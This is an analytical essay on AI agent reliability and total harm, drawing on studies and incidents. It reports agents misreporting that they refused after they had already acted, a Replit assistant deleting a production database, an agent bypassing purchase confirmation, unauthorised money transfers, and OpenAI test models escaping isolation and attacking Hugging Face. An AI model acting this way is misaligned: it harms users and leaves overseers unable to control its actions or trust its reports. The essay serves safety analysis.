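Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step, since the two training runs were otherwise the same. However, the version with written reasoning also learned far more from its training, as its reward shows, so the increase may partly come from a stronger habit of using tools. Switching on thinking in Qwen3-8B, a newer model, raised hallucinations only from 4.1% to 5.4% in the test with no tools, but from 36.2% to 56.8% in the test with an irrelevant tool. In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, thinking had stopped Qwen3 models from repeating their own errors, so it can reduce one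 type of mistake and increase another.

Preference training, the more effective remedy, trained the model to prefer the better of two responses. If the tool was missing, the better response was to say so. The training also included cases where the tool was available and the better response was to call it correctly, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. Hallucinations fell sharply, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". Two remedies and one model of 7 billion parameters are too little evidence for that claim, and they acknowledge that they did not test other remedies. Their tests also cover only single tool calls, while real agents make long series of them.

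### Agents that should have stopped

An agent may have all the tools it needs and still face a task it should not finish. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair were identical except that one had a flaw, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagreed. The agent should complete the sound task, and refuse the faulty one or ask a question about it. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore fails every pair.

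The 17 models tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, they handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the faulty ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both the sound and the faulty task correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Language models generated the tasks and judged the final responses, which could have introduced errors. However, three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how much a model's behaviour varies between runs.

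The models were no more careful when a faulty task involved an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They held back on 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of those that only required a report. In tasks where the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

Some agents also misreported what they had done. In 115 runs (2.6% of those on faulty tasks), the agent refused in words after it had failed to hold back. In almost all of these runs, it had already acted. A user who read only the final message in such a case would think nothing had happened.

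### From a wrong step to a loss

Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which the AI assistant of Replit, a company that sells coding tools, deleted a production database, which holds the live data a working service depends on. The assistant had been instructed not to do this, but instructions are only text in the model's input, and nothing forces the model to follow them. The deletion succeeded because the assistant had the necessary access. If it had been limited to a test copy, the same mistake would have left the live data intact. A recent backup would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have limited how much data was permanently lost.

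In 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase that its user had not authorised. Rabanser and colleagues report that the purchase bypassed user confirmation. Even if the order was small, the user lost control of their own money. A confirmation step protects the user only if the agent cannot bypass it. If the model has to trigger that step, a single error removes the protection. A payment service that rejects every charge until the user approves it would still work after such an error.

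The 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues involved no real money, but they show in more detail how a request leads to a loss. In one task, a user wanted an agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction, which would have left a real traveller with no flight. An agent could have avoided this using only what it had been told, by checking the new booking before cancelling the old one. A scaffold could enforce that order.

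In another task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a tool for verifying a payment was missing, and then transferred $500 without authorisation. Three models, including GPT-5.1, tried to transfer $5 million. The transfers failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money. A spending limit on the agent would have stopped them regardless of the balance.

A wrong answer can also cause harm when someone relies on it. New York City's government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) adds that the chatbot gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question. Narrow permissions would not have prevented the harm, because the chatbot caused it without changing any records.

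### What each remedy changes

A worked example helps to compare the remedies. Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 refunds a month, 800 of them for $100 and 200 for $1,000. It sends 2% of each size to the wrong person, so it makes 20 wrong payments and loses $5,600. The table shows what happens if the airline adopts one remedy at a time. The figures are invented, and they rest on these assumptions:

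- Better information halves the agent's errors.
- The agent asks about 50 refunds, including three-quarters of those it would have got wrong.
- A permission limit stops the agent from paying more than $100.
- A person who must confirm every payment notices three-quarters of the errors.
- An undo function recovers 90% of each wrong payment.

| Remedy | Correct refunds by the agent | Refunds that need a person | Wrong payments | Loss |
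|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 0 | 20 | $5,600 |
| Fewer invented facts | 990 | 0 | 10 | $2,800 |
| Asking when unsure | 945 | 50 | 5 | $1,400 |
| Narrow permissions | 784 | 200 | 16 | $1,600 |
| Confirmation of every payment | 980 | 1,000 | 5 | $1,400 |
| Undo | 980 | 0 | 20 | $560 |

Only the first remedy increases the number of refunds the agent gets right by itself. The order of the losses depends on the assumptions, and an airline with better reviewers or a slower bank would get different results.

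Developers can reduce invented facts by training the model or by giving it better information, such as the customer's real booking number. A registry check can also help if the scaffold sends the error back and the agent corrects its call. All of these make the agent more useful and more attractive to deploy. The gains may not last when the tools change. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* points out that researchers who adjusted models' internal activations to reduce tool errors had tested the method only with the tools they tuned it on.

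Asking when unsure prevents damage only if the agent asks before it acts, and needless questions reduce how much work it completes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Opus 4.7 was the most cautious of the leading models. It held back on 79.0% of the faulty tasks, compared with 65.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but handled only 76.5% of the sound tasks correctly, compared with Gemini's 90.5%. The two were almost level on complete pairs. A company with staff available to answer questions may prefer the cautious model, while one that wants to run agents overnight will find many tasks unfinished. Asking can also help an agent finish a task, for example when it learns the right booking number.

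**Narrow permissions.** A permission limit works whatever the cause of the mistake, and would also restrain an agent that knowingly exceeds its authority. It does not improve the agent's judgement. In the example, the agent still misdirects 2% of the small refunds, and a person now has to handle all the large ones. Because the limit caps the cost of any one mistake, an airline is more willing to let the agent handle small refunds unattended.

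**Confirmation before irreversible actions.** The Princeton submission describes human review as a backstop that makes moderate reliability acceptable, and credits it with the wide adoption of AI coding assistants. But review takes time. In the example, somebody has to look at 1,000 payments to catch 15 errors, and a reviewer who sees that many correct requests may stop reading them closely. The airline could reduce the burden by requiring confirmation only for the 200 large refunds. The same reviewer would still catch three of the four $1,000 errors, which would cut the loss to $2,600. Requiring confirmation makes an agent easier to use when a person is present, but it means the agent can't run unattended.

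**Backups and undo** don't prevent mistakes, but they reduce the damage from them, and they don't slow the agent down unless it has to wait for a backup to finish. The Princeton submission calls them especially important where no person checks an agent's output before it takes effect. They are also the remedy most likely to persuade a company to remove the reviewer, since in the example they cut the loss by 90% without any human work. That reduction depends on somebody noticing the wrong payments in time, which is harder if the agent has falsely reported success. Backups also can't reverse some actions, such as sending an email, and they must be kept out of the agent's reach, or a single mistake could destroy both the original and the backup.

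## How reliability widens deployment and what that does to total harm

The comparison of remedies assumed a fixed workload of 1,000 refunds a month. In practice, an airline that loses less on each refund has a reason to let the agent handle more refunds, and perhaps to stop checking the agent's work. Reliability research lowers the total damage from agents only if these responses add less damage than the improved reliability prevents.

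### The total-harm formula

The total accidental harm from agents in a year is the product of five factors:

*H* = *N* × *e* × *u* × *d* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of actions that agents take, and *e* is the share of those actions that are wrong. *u* is the share of errors that nobody catches in time, *d* is the share of uncaught errors that do damage, and *L* is the average loss from each damaging error.

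Suppose the airline's agent takes a million actions a year and gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 20% of the rest do damage, and each damaging error causes an average loss of $500. The agent makes 10,000 errors a year, of which 1,000 get past the reviewer and 200 do damage, for a total loss of $100,000. The table shows what happens when reliability research cuts the error rate tenfold and the airline responds in different ways.

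| What changes | Actions | Error rate | Errors nobody catches | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 million | 1% | 10% | $100,000 |
| Errors fall tenfold | 1 million | 0.1% | 10% | $10,000 |
| Errors fall tenfold, use grows fivefold | 5 million | 0.1% | 10% | $50,000 |
| Errors fall tenfold, use grows tenfold | 10 million | 0.1% | 10% | $100,000 |
| Errors fall tenfold, use grows twentyfold | 20 million | 0.1% | 10% | $200,000 |
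| Errors fall tenfold, the airline drops the reviewer | 1 million | 0.1% | 100% | $100,000 |
| Errors fall tenfold, use grows fivefold, no reviewer | 5 million | 0.1% | 100% | $500,000 |

If the reviewer stays, total harm falls only if use grows less than tenfold. Removing the reviewer cancels the whole gain even if use doesn't grow, because one action in 1,000 still goes wrong unnoticed, as before.

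Several smaller changes can together produce the same result because the factors multiply. Suppose the error rate falls to a tenth of its earlier level, but use triples, the share of errors that go uncaught triples, and the average loss rises by a fifth because the agent now handles larger refunds. Total harm is then 8% higher than before. Growth in use can be easy to overlook when it comes from the agent taking on longer tasks, which greater reliability makes possible.

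Dropping the reviewer may be a sensible business decision. Review prevents an average of 90 cents of damage per action at a 1% error rate, but only 9 cents at 0.1%. If a review costs 50 cents, the airline should pay for it before the improvement but not after. The expected harm per action is 10 cents both before the improvement with review and after it without review, and the airline saves the cost of the review.

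### Whether unreliability holds companies back

Making agents more reliable will greatly increase their use only if unreliability is what limits it now. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence. The researchers surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 development teams. Core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, was the top priority for 38% of practitioners, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

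The teams handled unreliability by limiting what their agents could do. About 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent investigated faults in live software but could only write bug reports for engineers. Teams that trusted their agents more could relax all these limits, which would raise the number of actions, the share of errors that nobody catches and the size of the losses.

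Yet companies deployed these agents despite their unreliability. About a quarter of the systems served between tens of thousands and over a million users a day. People usually checked the results. Only 31 teams answered the question about evaluation, but 74% of them relied on human evaluation. Just over half of the systems served a company's own employees, who could spot errors before they reached customers. Unreliability therefore seems to limit how much freedom companies give agents more than whether they use them. The survey can't show how many agents companies abandoned as too unreliable, and its respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. It also ended in October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

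There is some evidence that better agents need less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. A company that chose the second system could cut its reviewing by about a quarter.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the survey mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence about adoption. An AI interviewer questioned users of the company's Claude models in December 2025. People could name several concerns, and unreliability was the most common at 26.7%, compared with 22.3% for jobs and the economy. In a separate analysis, 37% said unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, while 22% said AI helps them decide. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability themselves, but lawyers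 were also the group most likely to say AI had improved their decisions.

All of these people were still using Claude, so unreliability had not made them stop. People who don't use AI may have other reasons. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that the most common fears were job losses (64%) and dependence on AI for thinking (56%).

People also give AI important work before it is fully reliable. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a study in which an outside group, the SALT Lab, found that over half of the Claude conversations it examined involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and usually adapted Claude's output before using it, so these users reviewed the work themselves. None of these studies measured how much use grows when errors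 fall, which is the most important figure for calculating total harm.

### What happens to the reviewer

A company can keep its reviewer and still lose the benefit of review, because the reviewer may gain less from careful checking as the AI becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI's output and earns money for each correct result. For example, if the pay is $1 per correct result and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a worker who catches nine errors in ten earns 0.9 cents more per item than one who approves everything. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, that difference falls to 0.09 cents, and the employer must pay $10 per correct result to restore it.

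Yin, Su and Li prove that every payment rule based only on accuracy has this problem. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the pay needed to keep the worker checking grows without limit, although the minimum they prove for complicated rules grows far more slowly than the tenfold rise in this example. Their model leaves out professional pride and fear of dismissal, which probably keep many reviewers working harder than the bonus alone would.

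They built on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists ways companies might respond to the cost of keeping people alert. They might rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, which would raise the share of errors nobody catches. They might instead delay adoption, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers engaged. So even in theory, companies don't always remove people when mistakes cost less and oversight costs more.

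Studies of older forms of automation show that people check less when a machine gives advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present, and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare faults, so checking may cost more when output is very accurate.

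People make similar mistakes when they oversee agents. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran generic checks, and so missed hidden defects while feeling confident. A catch rate of nine in ten may therefore be optimistic. But these studies did not compare more and less reliable agents, so they can't show how far the catch rate falls as agents improve.

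*Counting the Bandages* (2026) did vary the error rate the reviewer expected, but its reviewer was an AI. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial drafts by a weaker model and could look up to nine lines of a company's statement. It caught every defect when it made nine lookups and none when it made zero. When it could choose, it made either nine or zero in 96% of reviews, switching to zero as the stated defect rate fell somewhere between 5% and 2%. Reducing the defect rate from 5% to 2% could therefore cause the reviewer to stop checking and miss every remaining defect. The result comes from a single model and doesn't directly apply to people, but it matters to any company that plans to replace human reviewers with AI ones.

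Workers' skill may fade as well as their attention. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who learn partly from an AI's failures. As the AI fails less often, they have fewer chances to learn, and they must handle a larger share of cases themselves to keep their skill. The model implies that radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the AI. A hospital that did this would give up most of the time the AI saves.

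Employers can make the reviewer's job less monotonous by planting errors in the AI's outputs. Yin, Su and Li propose planting them in a small share of outputs and paying a bonus to a worker who corrects them. The incentive to check then depends on how many errors the employer plants, no matter how rarely the AI fails by itself. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time and the employer plants errors in 2% of items, the reviewer meets an error about once in 48 items instead of once in 1,000. The planted errors must resemble real ones. If the agent can make payments, the scaffold must also block any planted payment that the reviewer approves.

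The other way to preserve review is to make failures predictable. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, people can concentrate their checks if an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. The steady agent described earlier is therefore easier to supervise than one that fails one task in 1,000 at random. Reliability research that only makes failures rarer tends to weaken review, while research on consistency and calibration helps reviewers decide what to check.

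### Risk compensation

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, an effect called risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts Sam Peltzman's 1975 study, which linked seatbelt laws to more aggressive driving that offset part of the protection. A 2004 study linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. In 1982, Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, that people aim for a fixed level of risk and take more chances whenever a safety device lowers it. If he was right, safety devices would bring no lasting reduction in risk. A partial offset, like the one attributed to seatbelts, is evidence for the weaker claim that people give back some of the added safety.

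Efficiency can have a similar effect through price. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, describes how efficient technology lowers costs and so encourages more activity, which can offset or even reverse the environmental benefit. This rebound effect corresponds to more actions in the total-harm formula, while risk compensation is closer to dropping the reviewer.

A company that runs agents has weaker reasons for caution than a driver, who may be hurt in a crash, because the company can leave part of the loss with customers or strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In the airline example, review is worth 90 cents per action at first, but only 45 cents to an airline that bears half the losses, so that airline would not have paid 50 cents for a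 reviewer even before the agent improved.

In another respect, compensation by companies is easier to control, because a company has to decide to remove a reviewer, whereas a driver may speed up without noticing. Insurers and regulators can require the company to keep the reviewer. Some companies may also want to keep one. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice, not just as a temporary fix for weak agents. The evidence on seatbelts and helmets makes some compensation likely, but it doesn't show whether compensation by companies will offset a tenth of the gain or all of it.

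### When a partial fix does harm

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that safety research can make matters worse, because it may make an AI safe enough for a company to deploy before it is safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose each action by an agent is worth $1 to the company and causes an average of $3 of damage, half of it to the company and half to other people. The company would lose 50 cents per action, so it would keep the agent off the market.

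Researchers then halve the error rate, which cuts the damage to $1.50 per action. The company now bears 75 cents of that damage and makes a profit of 25 cents, so it deploys the agent. Other people lose 75 cents per action, so society as a whole loses 50 cents and is worse off than before the improvement. If researchers halve the error rate again, society gains 25 cents per action.

The result depends on who pays for the damage. A company that had to pay for all of it would have waited for the second improvement, and the research could not have caused a net loss. The argument is therefore strongest for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, and for harms that victims can't trace to an agent. It is weaker for harms such as a wrong refund that a customer reports the next day.

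Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed a formal model of a related problem in a 2022 working paper. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains the model, which Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive tool with Trager's help. In the model, companies compete to build powerful AI, and each chooses a point on a curve that shows the highest performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a company can get the same performance with less risk, or more performance with the same risk. Competition pushes companies toward more performance, which in some cases cancels the entire safety gain.

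Whether a breakthrough reduces risk depends on how much performance companies are holding back. Companies that care little about safety may already be building the highest-performing systems they can afford. They can't respond to a breakthrough by adding performance, so risk falls. Somewhat cautious companies are holding some performance back, and a small breakthrough may encourage them to use it. For them, only a large breakthrough is sure to reduce risk.

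Total risk can even end up higher than before the breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. For this to happen, the safety improvement must work at every level of performance, and a particular mathematical rule must determine who wins the competition. The model therefore supports the claim that competition erodes safety gains much better than the claim that safety research backfires.

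Trager and his co-authors studied a race to build advanced AI that might cause a disaster, so the model fits office agents only loosely. But if "performance" means the freedom a company gives its agent, the teams in the 2025 survey look like the somewhat cautious companies. They had limited their agents to short tasks and could easily relax those limits after a modest improvement.

Other work on races reaches mixed conclusions about what companies do with a safety gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely when that risk is low but not when it is high, so research that lowers the risk could remove a reason to slow down. In contrast, Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research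 enlarges the "safety budget" of a reasonable developer, who trades usefulness against safety. On that view, a developer with a more useful agent may accept more checks on it.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different reason why safety research might backfire. It argues that, without regulation, cautious laboratories will adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless ones will ignore them and pull ahead. This assumes that safety methods slow a laboratory down, but many reliability fixes make an agent more useful, so reckless laboratories would want them too. The argument applies better to fixes that make an agent less useful, such as having it stop and ask.

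Measuring reliability can also speed up deployment. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to production. They also warn that companies could use good scores to justify premature deployment if they treat those scores as sufficient. For example, a high score from tests with a human reviewer would be weak evidence of how the same agent performs alone.

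### Replies to the argument from wider use

More use brings more benefits as well as more harm. In the case where use grows twentyfold, the airline's yearly harm doubles to $200,000, but if each action saves $1 of work, the yearly benefits rise from $1 million to $20 million. Counting only the harm would make a very good change look bad. This argument is less persuasive when the benefits and losses fall on different people, as they would if the airline kept the savings and passengers bore the losses.

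The formula also leaves out mistakes by people. Employees used to do many of an agent's new tasks. If clerks send 0.5% of refunds to the wrong person and the agent sends 0.1%, moving refunds from clerks to the agent increases the harm from agents but reduces the harm to customers, as long as checks and the size of losses stay the same. Critics who point to growth in use need to subtract the accidents that people would have caused.

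Timing is another reason to make agents more reliable now. Companies already run agents for large numbers of people, and a lower error rate reduces their losses at once. The harm from wider use comes later and depends on how much companies use agents and how closely people review the work, which companies and governments can still change. But if companies widen use within weeks of an improvement, the immediate benefit will be brief.

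Even someone who wants slower adoption has better options than withholding reliability fixes. Companies already deploy unreliable agents when people check the output, so withholding a fix would not keep agents off the market, and existing users would still suffer the losses it could prevent. Agent developers also have commercial reasons to find the same fix themselves.

Policies can target the other factors in the formula directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that use AI and the provider that supplies it, and finds that fines increase investment in safety but make adoption less profitable, which might slow adoption. Fines would therefore tend to reduce both errors and use, as critics want. Requiring a person to confirm large or irreversible payments would prevent companies from dropping the reviewer as agents improve, though it would not keep the reviewer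 attentive.

These replies are weakest for an agent that nobody has deployed because it is too dangerous. It has no users to protect, so a partial fix prevents no harm today and may remove the last obstacle to deployment. If the losses would fall mainly on strangers and nobody could make the company pay for them, researchers would have good reason to wait for a more complete fix or for a regulator to impose limits.

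## Reliable agents with the wrong goal

The total-harm formula counts the harm that agents do by mistake. An agent can also do harm without making a mistake, by competently pursuing a goal it should not have. A user may have given it that goal, or its developers may have unintentionally instilled it in training. Greater reliability doesn't prevent this kind of harm and may increase it.

### Reliability and safety in engineering

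In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning events that cause unplanned and unacceptable losses. She argues that a system can have either one without the other, though engineers often treat them as the same.

One of Leveson's examples of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. Its landing legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded, which was expected. The software took these to mean the craft had landed, so it shut down the engines during the descent. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. As an example of unreliable but safe behaviour, Leveson cites human operators who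 ignore a prescribed procedure because following it would cause an accident.

An agent can fail in the same way as the lander. Suppose an airline tells its agent to release the seats of passengers the check-in system lists as absent. One evening the check-in system follows its own rules and lists everyone on a delayed connecting flight as absent, and the agent gives away all their seats, even though neither program has broken down. By contrast, an agent that fails on a third of refund requests is unreliable, but it is fairly safe if it can only draft payments for a clerk to approve.

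Leveson explains the difference in terms of requirements and constraints. For a chemical plant, producing chemicals is a requirement, and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it does so. A plant can meet its production target every day while leaking toxic material. For an agent, the user's task supplies the requirements, and the limits on what the agent may open, change or spend are constraints. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) similarly argue that employees can work very reliably towards their organisation's other goals while compromising safety. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost, NASA signalled to its shuttle staff that the schedule mattered most by giving them screensavers that counted down to a construction milestone for the space station.

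Engineers might try to remove the distinction by writing every constraint into the specification, so that breaking one counts as a failure. They would have to foresee every harmful way of completing the task, and the lander's designers did not foresee theirs. Even a complete specification would contain requirements that conflict. Leveson notes that the most effective protections against accidentally detonating a nuclear bomb also make it less likely to detonate when required. Similarly, an agent that stops whenever it is unsure of its authority will finish fewer tasks.

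### How fewer errors help a harmful plan

A single mistake can ruin a long plan, whether the plan is harmful or useful, so an agent that makes fewer mistakes is more likely to complete either kind. Most reliability methods work whatever the agent's goal is. For example, a scaffold that retries failed tool calls helps an agent that defrauds an airline's customers as much as one that serves them.

How much reliability helps depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Suppose a fraud takes 100 steps and an agent has a 37% chance of completing it. If nobody notices the failures, a criminal who runs the agent ten times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and a more reliable agent would only save time. But if the bank blocks the account after one failure, cutting the agent's errors tenfold raises the criminal's chance from 37% to 90%. A misaligned agent would often be in a similar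 position, because a clumsy attempt could alert its developers, who could then retrain it or shut it down.

Reliability can also strengthen safeguards. If a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, and its responses are independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting help at least once. Refusing every time would reduce that chance to zero. Research on consistency can therefore reduce misuse, although research on completing long tasks helps anyone who gets past the refusals.

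Keeping agents erratic would be a poor defence against bad goals, because erratic behaviour is hard to predict, test and correct. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority at random in one run out of 1,000. A developer who watches 100 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but customers who run the agent a million times will encounter about 1,000 violations. After attempting a fix, the developer would need about 3,000 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000. If the agent instead exceeded its authority every time it met a certain kind of task, one test on that kind of task would reveal the problem, and another would show whether the fix had worked.

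This advantage of consistency depends on the developer thinking to test the right kind of task. It also disappears if the agent can recognise a test, because an agent that behaved well in every test and badly in real use would look consistent to its developer.

### Whether stronger models fail erratically

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

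error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. A score of 0 means the model errs in the same way every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

In their software tests, the formula simplifies for a task with a single pass-or-fail check. If an agent passes with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. The table applies this to the steady and erratic agents described earlier and to an improved version of the erratic agent.

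| Agent | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always fails the same 40 tasks in 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic: 60% chance on every task | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Improved erratic agent: 90% chance on every task | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The improved agent makes a quarter as many errors, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias shrank faster than its variance. A high error-incoherence score therefore indicates what kind of errors an agent makes, not how many.

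Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models (o3-mini and o4-mini) and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 responses to each question. The tests covered science, general knowledge and 500 software repairs from SWE-bench. Other questions asked models how they would react to situations such as being disconnected. In one example, which the researchers chose because the answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to a question about disconnection on almost every run.

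Across these tests, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models often reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had higher error-incoherence, so success rates can't explain this pattern as they do the one in the table.

Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest ones, their errors tended to be more incoherent, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that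 the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They also cite an earlier survey in which one group ranked 60 entities, including animals, companies and AI models, by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. Only 11 people did the ranking, so this is evidence about opinions more than about AI.

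Critics on the forum LessWrong dispute what the measurements mean. RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, but it rarely errs and could still pursue a harmful goal very well. RobertM also argues that the small models in the imitation experiment missed their target because they lacked ability, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable model would have the wrong goal. In the discussion of the post, the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because they had measured only how consistent a model's errors were between runs. One of them maintained that a high share of variance is still reassuring, because an unintended goal would then be less likely to stay the same across copies of a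 model or over time. Hägele and colleagues revised their summary of the work to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

Their finding about the length of reasoning has also attracted criticism. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions might cause the pattern. A long argument may make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one, whichever model is reasoning. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the single measure mixes at least three kinds of failure, each with its own causes and remedies.

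In the METR results described earlier, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks, always failed about a third and sometimes passed the rest. This suggests that a large share of failures on long software tasks is systematic. If each run counts as a simple pass or fail, variance can account for at most about 17% of the error in such a pattern. This is consistent with the trend Hägele and colleagues found, because errors can become more erratic as tasks get longer and still be mostly systematic. But GPT-5 probably failed the tasks it always failed because it couldn't do them, so a large bias is not a sign of a bad goal.

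The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that 2025 models made errors that varied more between runs when they reasoned for longer. They give much less evidence about whether harmful behaviour would be erratic, because most of the tests measured wrong answers and faulty code, and the safety questions only asked models what they would do.

### What this means for reliability research

If most failures are erratic, reliability research addresses the main source of harm. Suppose an airline runs five independent copies of its agent and carries out an action only if at least three choose it. If each copy chose a harmful action at random 10% of the time, that action would go ahead less than 1% of the time. Similarly, when Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They warn that averaging is often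 impractical for agents, because an agent usually can't undo what it has done and try again. Copies could vote before acting, but only if developers build the vote into the scaffold.

If most failures are systematic, having copies of an agent vote can make things worse. If each copy chooses the harmful action 90% of the time, a majority vote among five independent copies raises the chance to over 99%. Real copies don't err independently. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, which makes them poor checks on one another. To prevent systematic failures, developers would have to change the agent's goal or restrict what it can do. Some reliability research would still help, because systematic failures are easier to reproduce.

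Hägele and colleagues see their results as a reason to do relatively more research on reward hacking and on specifying goals. They split bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers wanted. More capable models may come closer to doing what training rewards, with less variance, but capability won't correct the objective if developers reward the wrong thing. They worry that badly chosen objectives would then cause most of the remaining errors. On this view, reliability research could succeed completely and still leave agents that consistently pursue a badly specified goal.

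### Tests that spread to outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days competently pursuing a goal far beyond what their task allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in internal cybersecurity tests got around controls that should have isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable, unreleased research model.

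The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days.

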